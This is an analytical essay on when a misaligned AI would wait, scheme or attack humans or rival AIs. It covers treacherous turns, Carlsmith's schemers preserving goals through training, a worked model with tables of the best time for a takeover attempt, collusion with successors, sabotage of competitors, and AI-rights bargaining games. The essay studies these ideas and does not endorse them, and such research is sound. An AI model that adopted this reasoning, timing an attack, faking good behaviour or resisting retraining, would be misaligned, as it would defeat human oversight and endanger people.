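A war between a powerful AI and its rival would waste resources. Suppose that two equally strong AIs, which value resources in proportion to the amount they get, can split everything in half or fight a war that destroys a fifth of the resources and leaves the rest to the winner. Each expects 40% from fighting and 50% from sharing. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton asks why rational agents would end up with an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. His list of causes builds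 on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war.

One cause of war is private information. If each AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% from the war and refuses an equal split, though they can't both be right. They could find out who is stronger by showing each other their forces, but doing so might reveal a weakness. Clifton suggests that each side could make copies of itself, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain.

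The AIs may also be unable to make binding promises. If one will soon be much stronger, the other may attack now because it can't trust the first to honour their division of resources later. They might solve this by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

Even perfectly reliable promises can cause a war if the two sides make them separately. Suppose each AI, unsure what the other will do, binds itself to fight unless it gets 60% of the resources. The demands add up to 120%, and neither AI can back down. Better technology for making commitments doesn't remove this danger and could increase it. Clifton proposes a partial remedy, conditional commitments, in which each AI agrees in advance to try another round of bargaining if their first demands are incompatible.

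Some prizes are hard to divide, such as Clifton's example of a holy site that two countries want. The countries could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to. Galaxies are easier to share, but two AIs might have more trouble over the Earth if each wanted the whole planet.

An AI may also lose less from war than it appears to if it has a taste for conflict. A spiteful AI values harm to its opponent, and an unforgiving one would rather punish the other side forever than accept a settlement it didn't choose. Clifton thinks it unlikely that any AI would have such strong preferences for conflict that it lost nothing from war, but weaker ones would still make other causes of war more dangerous. Training could produce these preferences by accident. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest relative to the others, an AI can benefit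 from lowering its own score as long as it lowers its competitors' scores more.

Very capable AIs might overcome many of these problems, but Clifton sees particular danger in the early stages, when several AIs are becoming powerful at once. They may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another or design successors that others can trust, and an AI that stopped to make itself more transparent could fall behind. A rival that humans built soon after the first powerful AI would appear during this period.

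An AI with a proportional goal loses 50% of the resources if it shares them with a rival and expects to lose 60% if the two fight, so a 10% chance of a rival gives it an expected loss of 5% or 6%. With the satiable goal, the same chance gives an expected loss of about 0.01% if the two would share and about 5% if they would fight. An AI that is easy to satisfy therefore has almost no reason to stop humans from building a rival it expects to share with, but if it expects a war, it has nearly as much reason to stop them as an AI with a proportional goal.

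## How long an AI can afford to wait

An AI with a 60% chance of overpowering humans today might have a 90% chance in a few years, if it is still running and still has the same goal. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes how it might use those years. In what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", a weak AI behaves better and better as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

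In his story, driverless vehicles and military robots make fewer mistakes as they improve, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves well, so they let it out. They have learned little from the test, because an AI that meant to strike later would also have behaved well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares such an AI to the elder daughters in *King Lear*, who flatter their father while he still has a kingdom to divide.

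The post *Treacherous Turn* mentions two abilities that an AI might gain at different times: taking what it wants by force, and resisting operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. An AI that could already resist its operators would have little reason to hurry, but one that couldn't might lose its chance while it was still building strength.

Because of this danger, some people expect earlier and weaker takeover attempts than Bostrom describes. While the AI waits, training might change its goal, or the developers might apply a new alignment technique. They might also abandon the AI because a competitor had a better one or the board had fired the chief executive. If these people are right, the first AI to attempt a takeover might be well below human level at many tasks and have some of the bugs and weaknesses of today's language models, so humans would have a better chance of stopping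 it.

In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors are only a month behind the leading company, whose best AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. In one ending of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the company discovers the misalignment and shuts Agent-4 down. The group thinks it plausible that such an AI would not "go down without a fight."

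### When waiting would pay

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined the conditions under which an AI would gain by waiting. He calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, assuming the AI was somewhat above human level, pursued its goals coherently and understood its own situation.

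The AI's goal has to last until some AI with that goal can escape. Carlsmith imagined three hypothetical models, one per year, and called them GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8. GPT-6 secretly wants to make a certain data structure, but its developer's security is good enough that only GPT-8 will be able to escape. Even if good behaviour protects GPT-6's goal during its own training, GPT-8 may want something else. To pass its goal on, GPT-6 would have to influence GPT-7's training while people monitored it, and GPT-7 would have to do the same with GPT-8's.

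The eventual attempt also has to be likely enough to succeed, and what counts as success depends on the AI. Some AIs might be content to move freely around the internet while humans still controlled the world, but others would gain little from anything short of a takeover. Copying itself to an outside server might be easy for an AI even if taking over the world were still very hard.

An AI that cares only about getting gold coins over the next six months has no reason to wait for an escape that is at least a year away. Other AIs might doubt that they would get much of the power if they waited. An AI at a second-tier company might foresee a general AI uprising in a few years, but also that many AIs with different values would by then be competing for power, which could leave it with a small share or nothing.

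Finally, waiting has to be better for the AI than whatever it could get now. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could make a dozen during training before its developers caught and modified it. It would give up the dozen for even a tiny chance of filling galaxies with paperclips, whereas an AI that wanted at least one paperclip would probably take the dozen. Carlsmith points out that many people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but few try to start billion-dollar companies, because seeking power has downsides and might not work.

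### A model of the best time to act

A simple model can show how an AI might weigh growing strength against the risk of losing its chance. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the AI makes it after t years. Let r be the loss rate, the chance per year that replacement, retraining or a stronger rival ends the AI's opportunity to act. The chance that the opportunity still exists after t years is then exp(-rt). Full success is worth 1 to the AI, and failure is worth 0, as is losing the opportunity. A plan to attempt a takeover at time t is therefore worth

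exp(-rt) × p(t).

The AI chooses the time that maximizes this value. It gains by waiting as long as its chance of success is growing, in percentage terms, faster than the loss rate. This means p'(t) ÷ p(t) is greater than r, where p'(t) is the rate at which the chance of success is growing.

Suppose the AI's chance of success after waiting t years is p(t) = 0.9 - 0.8 × exp(-0.5t). It starts at 10%, reaches 41% after one year and 61% after two, and never exceeds 90%.

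| Loss rate per year | Chance of loss within a year | Best time for the attempt | Chance of success at that time | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 4.6 years | 82% | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1.7 years | 56% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 63% | 7 months | 30% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 98% | at once | 10% | 0.10 |

Suppose the AI could instead choose restraint in return for a secure share of resources worth 0.4. Restraint is then better than the attempt if the loss rate is above about 0.21. For example, the attempt is worth 0.34 at a loss rate of 0.3 and 0.65 at a loss rate of 0.05.

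The early-attempt hypothesis is therefore only half right in this model. A high loss rate makes the best time for an attempt earlier, but it also makes the attempt worth less, so an AI with a good enough alternative won't make one.

The value of the plan equals the probability that this AI takes over if it follows the plan. Raising the loss rate from 0.05 to 0.3 reduces that probability from 65% to 34%. Humans gain less from this increase if every replacement is misaligned too. If each new AI started with a 10% chance of success and the series ended with the first takeover attempt, the probability that one of them eventually took over would fall from 82% to 56%.

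A high loss rate makes restraint more attractive only if the reward for restraint is still delivered after the AI is replaced. Suppose the developers promise the AI a reward worth 0.4 in five years, but only if it is still running. At a loss rate of 0.3, that promise is worth about 0.09 today. The reward would have to arrive within about seven months to be worth more than the attempt. If the AI wanted digits of pi, a fund to keep computing them after the AI was deleted would avoid this problem.

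An AI that accepts restraint may also later regret it. At a loss rate of 0.3, an AI that has survived seven months and kept growing stronger would value the attempt at more than 0.4, because it has already survived part of the risk. After 1.7 years, an attempt would have a 56% chance of success. Humans would have to limit the AI's growth in power or increase its reward to keep its restraint rational.

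### Other assumptions about risk and reward

Some of Carlsmith's conditions are easy to add to the model. If the AI expected only half the power after a takeover, every takeover plan would be worth half as much, and the best time would stay the same. At a loss rate of 0.05, the attempt would then be worth 0.33, and restraint would be worth more. Impatience affects timing in the same way as the loss rate, so an AI that faces a loss rate of 0.05 and discounts the future by 0.25 a year would choose the same time as a patient AI that faces a loss rate of 0.3.

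A constant loss rate means the AI never knows when its opportunity will end. If it knew it would run safely for exactly one year, it could wait until the last moment and have a 41% chance of success. With a loss rate of 1 per year, it would also last one year on average, but its best plan would be worth only 0.17. An announced retirement date could therefore make an attempt much more attractive, unless the announcement came with a reward for accepting retirement.

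Competition from other AIs can also count as a loss rate. Suppose that, after humans lose, all the AIs have an equal chance of winning the final contest. If one AI's chance of defeating humans doubles every year while the number of competitors grows by half, that AI gains by waiting. If its chance grows by half while the number of competitors doubles, it does better to attack at once, even if that chance is only 1%. So the AIs that improve most slowly may have the strongest reason to make attempts that will probably fail. They could also try to slow their competitors down, for instance by sabotaging other AI companies.

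The result changes if the AI is already strong enough to win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) assumes that a confrontation with humans always succeeds but carries a one-off penalty. The AI earns the same reward at every step and faces a constant chance of shutdown. Because it has no strength left to build, waiting never improves its odds. It should therefore confront humans either at once or never, and it has no reason for a treacherous turn. In Saklakov's example, the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. Compliance is then worth about 50 steps' reward and confrontation is worth 99 minus the penalty, so the AI confronts humans unless the penalty is more than about 49 steps' reward.

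### Whether the goal would survive training

The early-attempt hypothesis relies heavily on the assumption that training would change the AI's goal. Training usually works by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to an AI, each in a direction that would have improved its score. Some people expect a schemer's goal to stop changing once the schemer starts aiming for the highest score, since only its skills would still need improvement. Carlsmith doubts this idea, which he calls the crystallization hypothesis.

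Carlsmith imagines that a trillionaire offers him billions of dollars for good causes if he first stacks bricks in a desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. He suspects that he would end up loving well-stacked bricks, because the habits and impulses that make someone good at a task are hard to separate from what that person values. If an AI's skills and goals are similarly hard to separate, training that improves its skills may also change its goals.

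Carlsmith credits Grace with another objection. An AI that behaves well so that it can make paperclips later gets the same score as one that behaves well so that it can make staples later, so the score doesn't keep the first goal from drifting into the second. Carlsmith guesses that an AI that foresaw this wouldn't play along with training at all, unless AIs with different goals had some elaborate way of cooperating.

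The AI might tolerate some drift in its goals. If training turned a paperclip maximiser into one that wanted only blue paperclips, it would have to spend some resources on paint, but the original AI would still much prefer this to most other outcomes. A long series of small changes is more dangerous, because the AI might accept each one and end up with a goal that it would have fought to avoid at the start but no longer wanted to resist.

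Even a large change to an AI's values might not justify an early attempt. Someone trapped in the brick-stacking desert might keep more of his values by stacking bricks than by making a doomed escape attempt, if the machine would alter him even more after he failed.

An AI might also try to protect its goal directly. It could arrange its own mind to perform badly whenever the goal changed, which would steer gradient descent away from such changes. Carlsmith thinks this would be pretty hard for any AI that isn't wildly superhuman. If an AI learned to do it before it was strong enough for a takeover, training would no longer give it a reason to hurry. The company might still abandon it, but in any one year that risk is probably smaller than the risk of training changing an unprotected goal.

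### Successors with similar goals

Bostrom writes that an AI might not care whether it survives, because it expects the programmers to build another system with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a way that made the engineers who examined it believe they had learned something important and put more trust in the next system.

Carlsmith considers similar goals among AIs one of the most worrying reasons for an AI to scheme. He expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's than to any given human's, since the two models would have similar designs and training data. But he thinks that different training might make AIs' values diverge more than people's do.

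The waiting model can include this kind of similarity. Suppose an AI values a successor's takeover five sixths as much as its own, and each successor continues from the point where the last one stopped. The AI then loses only a sixth of the value with each replacement, so a loss rate of 0.3 has the same effect as one of 0.05. The AI plans for an attempt after 4.6 years instead of 1.7, and restraint worth 0.4 is no longer enough to make it give up the plan. An AI that identifies more with its successors is less likely to act early, but humans would have to offer it more to give up the plan.

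An AI might also help a successor with different goals in the hope of repayment. For example, GPT-6 could hide a weakness in some code for GPT-8 to use in its escape, but GPT-8 could then keep everything for itself. Yudkowsky thinks AIs could make such deals by predicting each other's decisions accurately enough. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but isn't sure AIs only somewhat above human level could do this.

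It is uncertain whether people would notice a series of AIs waiting for one another. If the tendency to pursue hidden goals grows gradually from one generation to the next, people should see it in everyday use long before any AI could take over. But if the AIs are allies, those capable of hiding their goals might all do so. Researchers would then catch only the AIs that were bad at hiding their goals, and those AIs might be a poor guide to the rest.

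### Whether early systems would reason this way

The first AI with a real chance of taking over might be excellent at hacking or biology but poor at thinking about its own future. Some such AIs would probably act too soon, and others would wait too long. To have even a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, an AI does seem to need to be fairly rational about planning in general. But it could still reason badly about changes to its own goals, since its training may never have tested that.

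Training could even encourage an AI to wait too long. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that an AI comes to believe falsely that good behaviour will preserve its goal, because that belief motivates it to score well. Overconfidence could cause the opposite mistake. At a loss rate of 0.3, an AI that overestimated its chance of success by a fifth at every date would value the attempt at just over 0.40 and reject restraint.

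*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple AI agents that learned by trial and error. Researchers designed environments that rewarded such a turn, with a signal or another agent standing in for the human observer. No agent learned to make one on its own, though the researchers could easily train agents to do so by tampering with the training data or giving them examples to imitate. The result is weak evidence about language models, which can read about the strategy instead of having to discover it by trial and error.

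Language models have also differed in how they respond to a shorter future. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which models from Google and OpenAI played a repeated game, choosing each round whether to cooperate or defect. As the chance that the game would end after each round rose from 10% to 25%, the probability that Google's Gemini would cooperate again after its opponent had exploited it fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. At 75%, Gemini always defected. OpenAI's model became more willing to return to cooperation as the game became likely to end sooner. Only Gemini's response fits the idea that an AI with little time left will act more ruthlessly. Experiments in which models learn that they are about to be replaced are a better test of that idea, because replacement is much more serious than the end of a game.

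### Options besides a takeover

Even if an AI's best time to attack is early, it may do better not to attack at all. In the model, an AI with a loss rate of 4 should attack at once if it attacks at all, but the attack is worth only 0.10, so any alternative worth more than a tenth of full success is better. The AI might try to trade with humans or seek legal rights, but it would have to admit that its goals differ from theirs, which might lead its developers to retrain it.

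The AI could also try to persuade people that its goals are worth pursuing. Retraining or deleting it wouldn't erase what it had already written. If it had convinced some mathematicians to keep computing digits of pi, they could continue after its successor replaced it.

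## Game models of an AI and humans who may attack each other

In the waiting model, humans shut down or replace the AI at a fixed rate, whatever it does. In a game model, humans choose whether to attack based on what they expect the AI to do.

Salib and Goldstein offer what they believe is the first formal game between humans and an AI of roughly human ability. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each attacker would try to make the result permanent, since an opponent that recovered could strike back. Current law gives an AI neither rights nor duties, so they call this situation the state of nature. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

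| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium even though each side would get three times as much if both ignored each other.

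The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. Each side must gain more from attacking alone than from peace, because the winner takes what the other side would have used. Each must also do better by fighting back than by being a passive victim. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The order may be wrong for an AI with a satiable goal, which has little to gain from a surprise attack and could still lose everything.

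The humans' payoffs depend on the incentives of the company that owns the AI. The company wants all the value the AI can produce. An AI that wants digits of pi can't pursue them only in its spare time, because the company owns all its time and everything it earns. At best, the hours it spends on pi are a loss to the company. The company would therefore gain by replacing an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. If a perfectly aligned AI were worth $10 billion a year and value rose in proportion to shared goals, the replacement would be worth $4 billion a year more. Shutting down the first AI without a replacement would lose the company $4 billion a year. The prospect of a successor is thus much of the humans' reason to attack, even though the successor isn't a player in the game.

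### A right not to be shut down

Threats of punishment can't deter an AI that already expects humans to delete it. Salib and Goldstein therefore consider giving it something to lose, starting with a legal right not to be shut down or reprogrammed. Humans could still make it work for them nearly all the time. In their example, an AI with this right gets 1,500 by obeying instead of 0, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking. Humans who exploit it get 3,500 instead of 5,000, but that is still more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it.

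This peace lasts only while humans exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

The safe equilibrium is also sensitive to the payoffs. The right has to transfer more than 1,000 to the AI, or the AI will attack, and leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the AI. A transfer can do both only if a lone attack was worth more than 4,000 to humans before the transfer. Salib and Goldstein show that at 3,999 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can produce a safe equilibrium.

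As the payoffs change, the right becomes useless more gradually than this suggests. They consider only equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. If the sides can choose at random, a transfer of 1,001 produces an equilibrium in which the AI attacks with a probability of about 0.2% when a lone attack is worth 3,999, and about 33% when it is worth 3,500.

Their objection about credibility is more serious. Whatever the right gives the AI comes out of the humans' share, so humans gain more by abolishing a more generous right. An AI that expected this would face the first game again, and an AI that was growing stronger would have more reason to expect it.

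### Peace through trade

A trade can make both the AI and humans better off, so neither has to give up value to keep the other peaceful. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time.

Salib and Goldstein start with a single sale. The seller values some goods at 1, while the buyer values them at 6 and offers to pay 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. Without a contract, the buyer would do better to take the goods without paying, and the seller to take the money without delivering. Expecting this, they don't trade, and each is left with 1. A contract lets the victim of a broken promise sue, which lowers the payoff from cheating from 5 to 2, so both keep their promises.

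To support bargains between AIs and humans, Salib and Goldstein would give AIs three kinds of rights that companies already have. Contract rights would make the bargains enforceable. Property rights would let an AI keep what it earns, which its owner could otherwise seize. Tort rights would let it sue anyone who damages it or its property. Without them, a customer could threaten to destroy the AI instead of making it an offer. Fines would also begin to deter AIs, because an AI would have property to lose. Salib and Goldstein would not grant rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, which could let an AI build up strength quickly or in secret.

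A sale worth 3 seems trivial beside a surprise attack worth 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and can attack only once. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned more than 5,000. The game then has these payoffs, again with the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

If humans trade, the AI now does better by trading too. If they attack, it still does better by attacking, because 1,000 is more than 0. The same is true for humans, so the result is an assurance game. Trade has made peace an equilibrium, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

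### How long the trade must last

The figure of 1,667 sales assumes that a sale far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would, in general, only increase the number of sales required. That is true only if the discounting is mild. Suppose that after each sale there is a probability h that the company replaces the AI. The expected gain from all sales is then 3 ÷ h, which is more than 5,000 only if h is below 0.06%. If h is higher, even an unlimited number of sales isn't enough.

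If the loss rate in the waiting model is 0.3 per year, an AI would need to make more than 500 such sales a year to meet this condition. A year's trade would then be worth more than 30% of everything the AI could win in a successful surprise attack. At a loss rate of 0.05, 5% would be enough. An AI with millions of customers might well earn that much, but its trade has to be worth more as the risk of replacement rises.

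In the model, an AI that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real AI would probably keep its earnings, so only future trade could discourage it from attacking, and it would compare the value of that trade with the value of an attack. If both sides knew which sale would be the last, each would have reason to attack at that point. Expecting this, each would have reason to attack one sale earlier, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful equilibrium requires a game with no fixed end. Announcing a date on which a successor would take over all the AI's customers could give the game a fixed end.

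### How much trust peace needs

In an assurance game, each side's decision depends on how likely it thinks the other is to attack. Let V be the value of trade to the AI if humans don't attack, and q the probability it assigns to a human attack. The AI's expected payoff is (1 − q) × V from trading and 1,000q + 5,000 × (1 − q) from attacking, so trading is better if q is below (V − 5,000) ÷ (V − 4,000).

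| Value of continued trade | Highest chance of a human attack at which the AI still trades |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

When trade is worth barely more than a surprise attack, a one-in-a-thousand chance of betrayal is enough to make the AI attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that the peaceful equilibrium is favoured by two standard tests, payoff dominance and risk dominance. It is payoff dominant because it is better for both sides. It is risk dominant if peace is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or stay peaceful. This requires the payoff from trade to be above 6,000, which the "more than 5,000" in their game does not guarantee, but they expect the real gains from trade to be far larger.

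They suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. Humans could exploit a weak AI without risk, so choosing not to would be a sacrifice that signals good faith. A later, stronger AI would then have some reason to set q low. If the rights proved to be a mistake, people could presumably withdraw them after a frightening incident, but that possibility must also make the rights less reassuring.

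Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely among people. Salib and Goldstein cite Jha's finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial by Jha and Shayo, in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, neither group could switch off the other and replace it with a more agreeable version, as humans might be able to do with an AI.

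Humans and an AI can also come to depend on each other before any law changes. If the AI already manages supply chains and power grids, while people run the power plants and repair the data centres, war would harm both sides more. In one extension of the game, each side gets 500 if both attack and 3,500 if neither does. Attacking alone gives the AI 4,000 or humans 3,000. The AI still does better by attacking, and humans who foresee this also attack, although they would have preferred peace with a peaceful AI.

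With deeper dependence, the extension raises the payoff from peace to 4,000 for each side and lowers the payoff from attacking while the other side does not to 3,000 for the AI and 2,000 for humans. This is an assurance game even if the two sides meet only once. The AI keeps the peace if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two thirds, and humans keep it if they think the chance of an AI attack is below 80%. A moderate amount of dependence may therefore do little to prevent an attack if the AI could manage without people.

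### An AI that is sure to win

Saklakov reaches a bleaker conclusion, using the model in which confrontation always succeeds. He measures the AI's motive by a quantity called delta (Δ), the value of confronting humans now minus the value of never doing so:

Δ = [γr ÷ (1 − γ) − C] − r ÷ [1 − γ(1 − p)]

Here r is the AI's reward at each step, C is the one-off loss from confrontation, and p is the chance of shutdown per step. The discount factor γ is 0.99 if the AI values a reward one step away at 99% of the same reward now. The first bracket describes an AI that loses C and one step's reward, and is safe from then on. The last term describes an AI that never rebels and may lose all remaining reward at any step.

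The earlier threshold of about 49 steps' reward is the cost of confrontation at which Δ falls to zero when γ is 0.99 and p is 1%. For a less patient AI, with a γ of 0.9, the threshold is only about 3.74 steps' reward even if p is 10%. For a very impatient AI, with a γ of 0.5, Δ is negative even when p is 50% and that cost is zero.

Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. He describes most of the payoffs in words:

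| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | High for both | Very low for humans; the AI gets the value of confrontation |
| Humans shut it down first | Moderate for humans; 0 for the AI | Low for both |

He concludes that there is no stable peace if Δ is zero or positive, and that peace can be an equilibrium if Δ is negative. The first conclusion follows when Δ is positive, because the AI would fight humans who trusted it, so they wouldn't trust it. It doesn't quite follow when Δ is zero, because the AI then gains nothing by switching to an attack, so peace is still a Nash equilibrium.

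A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace either. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium if the AI would get anything more than 0 by fighting humans who were trying to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein arrive at the same assurance game by adding trade.

A larger problem is that Saklakov keeps the chance of shutdown at p even when humans trust the AI and leave it running. If trust meant that they would never shut it down, p would be 0 and Δ would equal −C − r. That is negative for every AI in the model, however patient or misaligned, because confrontation would carry a penalty and bring no extra safety. The model therefore shows that a sufficiently patient AI would fight people who might still shut it down, but not that it would fight people who had credibly ruled that out.

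They wouldn't have to stop completely. With a γ of 0.99 and a confrontation cost equal to 10 steps of reward, Δ becomes negative once the chance of shutdown falls below about 0.12% per step. Saklakov suggests that governments could cooperate to keep the chance of shutdown low. Keeping it low would be difficult for a company that regularly replaces its models, since the AI loses its future rewards whether the company retires it out of fear or to make room for a better product.

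The model also gives the AI the same reward per step before and after a takeover. If trade with people doubled its reward while it cooperated, then at a γ of 0.99 and a shutdown chance of 1%, cooperation would be worth about 100.5 and confrontation at most 99. The AI would then leave humans alone even if it were certain to win. But a takeover that doubled its reward would make confrontation more attractive, so the result depends on how much more the AI could do with the whole world than with its share.

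### When humans can replace their trading partner

Both models have a single AI. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic, since millions of copies with the same goals could act as one. They also suggest that the first AI of this kind may crowd out investment in others, leaving it without a rival. But in their model, the company attacks its AI because it can get a better-aligned one, and that motive largely disappears if nobody invests in another. Both claims could be true if outside investors gave up while the AI's own developer kept building new ones, but then the AI would still face a successor.

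A successor also weakens the case for peace through trade. In the assurance game, humans who destroy the AI lose all future trade, but if a successor is ready, they lose only one trading partner. Suppose peaceful trade with the first AI is worth 10,000 to each side. Humans could instead shut it down without a fight, gain 5,000, and then earn another 6,000 by trading with the successor. That totals 11,000, so humans do better by attacking even if the first AI is peaceful. The AI can predict this, so it attacks too, and mutual attack is again the only equilibrium.

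The successor might remember what happened to its predecessor and deal more cautiously with people. If its trade were then worth only 4,000 to them, betraying the first AI would bring them 9,000, less than they would get by keeping the peace. Humans who expect to build many AIs therefore have some reason to treat the first one well. The argument is weaker if they can train each new AI not to mind the betrayal, or if they own the successor outright and take everything it produces.

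Treating humans as one player also ignores their conflicting interests. Society as a whole might gain from trading with a misaligned AI, but the company that owns the AI would lose valuable property. Salib and Goldstein don't expect companies to voluntarily give outdated, less aligned systems their own bank accounts, so they want the law to require it. They expect judges and police to enforce such a law by default. The company would still have good reason to lobby against it, and an AI estimating q would have to consider how the next election might go.

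Additional players could also make an attack more likely. Saklakov suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other. Human factions might also compete by offering the AI rewards for its loyalty. He doesn't solve these larger games, but he conjectures that a single AI with a non-negative Δ could draw all the others into a conflict, so peace might require every AI to have something to lose.

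### Whether human work would stay useful

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to sell that the AI wants. They could start by selling land, energy and computers, but the AI would eventually have bought all it wanted. After that, Salib and Goldstein's argument depends mainly on people selling their labour.

People might remain better than AIs at a few jobs, such as delicate work with their hands. Even if they didn't, they could have a comparative advantage, which means they give up less than the AI does by doing a particular job. Salib and Goldstein use the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Preparing her own tax return would take her half an hour and lose her $500 of paid work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is twice as fast. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay people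 to maintain its servers, because every chip it used to control a repair robot would be one fewer for finding primes.

The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People are useful to an AI that is short of chips, because they don't need advanced chips to live, but if the AI is short of energy, they compete with it for the resource it values most. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They add that a more capable AI might end its energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again.

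Comparative advantage shows that an AI does better by hiring people than by doing all the work itself, but an AI deciding whether to attack also has to compare trade with taking what people own. Their labour might be worth less to it than their land and sunlight. The AI could also build simple robots that needed few chips, or hire a weaker AI. In that case a later system would compete with people for the jobs that gave the first AI a reason to spare them.

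### An AI that becomes too strong to need peace

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that the rights they propose would restrain an AI that could win with almost no risk or loss. In their view, such an AI would have to defeat people before they could destroy the things it wanted. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could disable the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI far more than it hurt people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. An off switch that only sometimes worked would also make an attack riskier.

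The rights could help an AI reach that level. It might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to buy computers and influence, and attack once it no longer needed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would base penalties on how much a violation would help the AI escape control. They also argue that rights can't make war more likely, because an AI without rights would attack anyway. At worst, rights would postpone the war and make it more destructive.

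That argument depends on its starting assumption that the AI and humans are in a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI without rights would have kept the peace, because it was easily satisfied or already depended on people, then giving it the means to grow stronger could create a new danger. Rights that protect an AI from deletion also reduce its loss rate, which makes a later takeover attempt worth more in the waiting model. To keep such an AI peaceful, trade would have to be worth more to it than the extra strength it could gain by waiting in safety.

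## Bargaining when the next system will shift the balance of power

Because war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, both could do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. James Fearon, whose work Clifton drew on, asked in 1995 why rational sides sometimes fight anyway. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's reasoning to AIs with roughly human abilities. In this bargaining model, the two sides can offer each other a share of the resources, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that Goldstein and Salib studied, they can only attack or hold back.

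In Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original total, from fighting. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives the AI between 40% and 60%.

More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning and c the fraction of the total that war destroys. Both sides prefer a division to war if the AI's share is between p(1 − c) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − c), but that is the humans' minimum share.) These limits are always c apart, so an acceptable division exists however unequal the two sides are. For example, if war destroys 20% of the total, an AI with a 90% chance of winning would demand at least 72%, but humans would rather accept the other 28% than fight for an expected 8%.

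According to Goldstein, rational sides fight mainly because they disagree about who would win, or because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Training a successor AI can cause both problems.

### A successor that strengthens humans

In 2006, the political scientist Robert Powell described war as a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. The side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the side growing weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance. Goldstein points out that this can happen even if both sides have perfect information.

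Suppose the company's next model will obey its owners and raise the humans' chance of defeating the present AI from 50% to 90%. Once it is running, humans can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, from a war, so they will leave the AI at most 28%. The AI can expect 40% by fighting now, so it attacks before the successor is ready. A lasting equal split would have given each side 50%, but humans would have had a strong reason to renegotiate it a year later.

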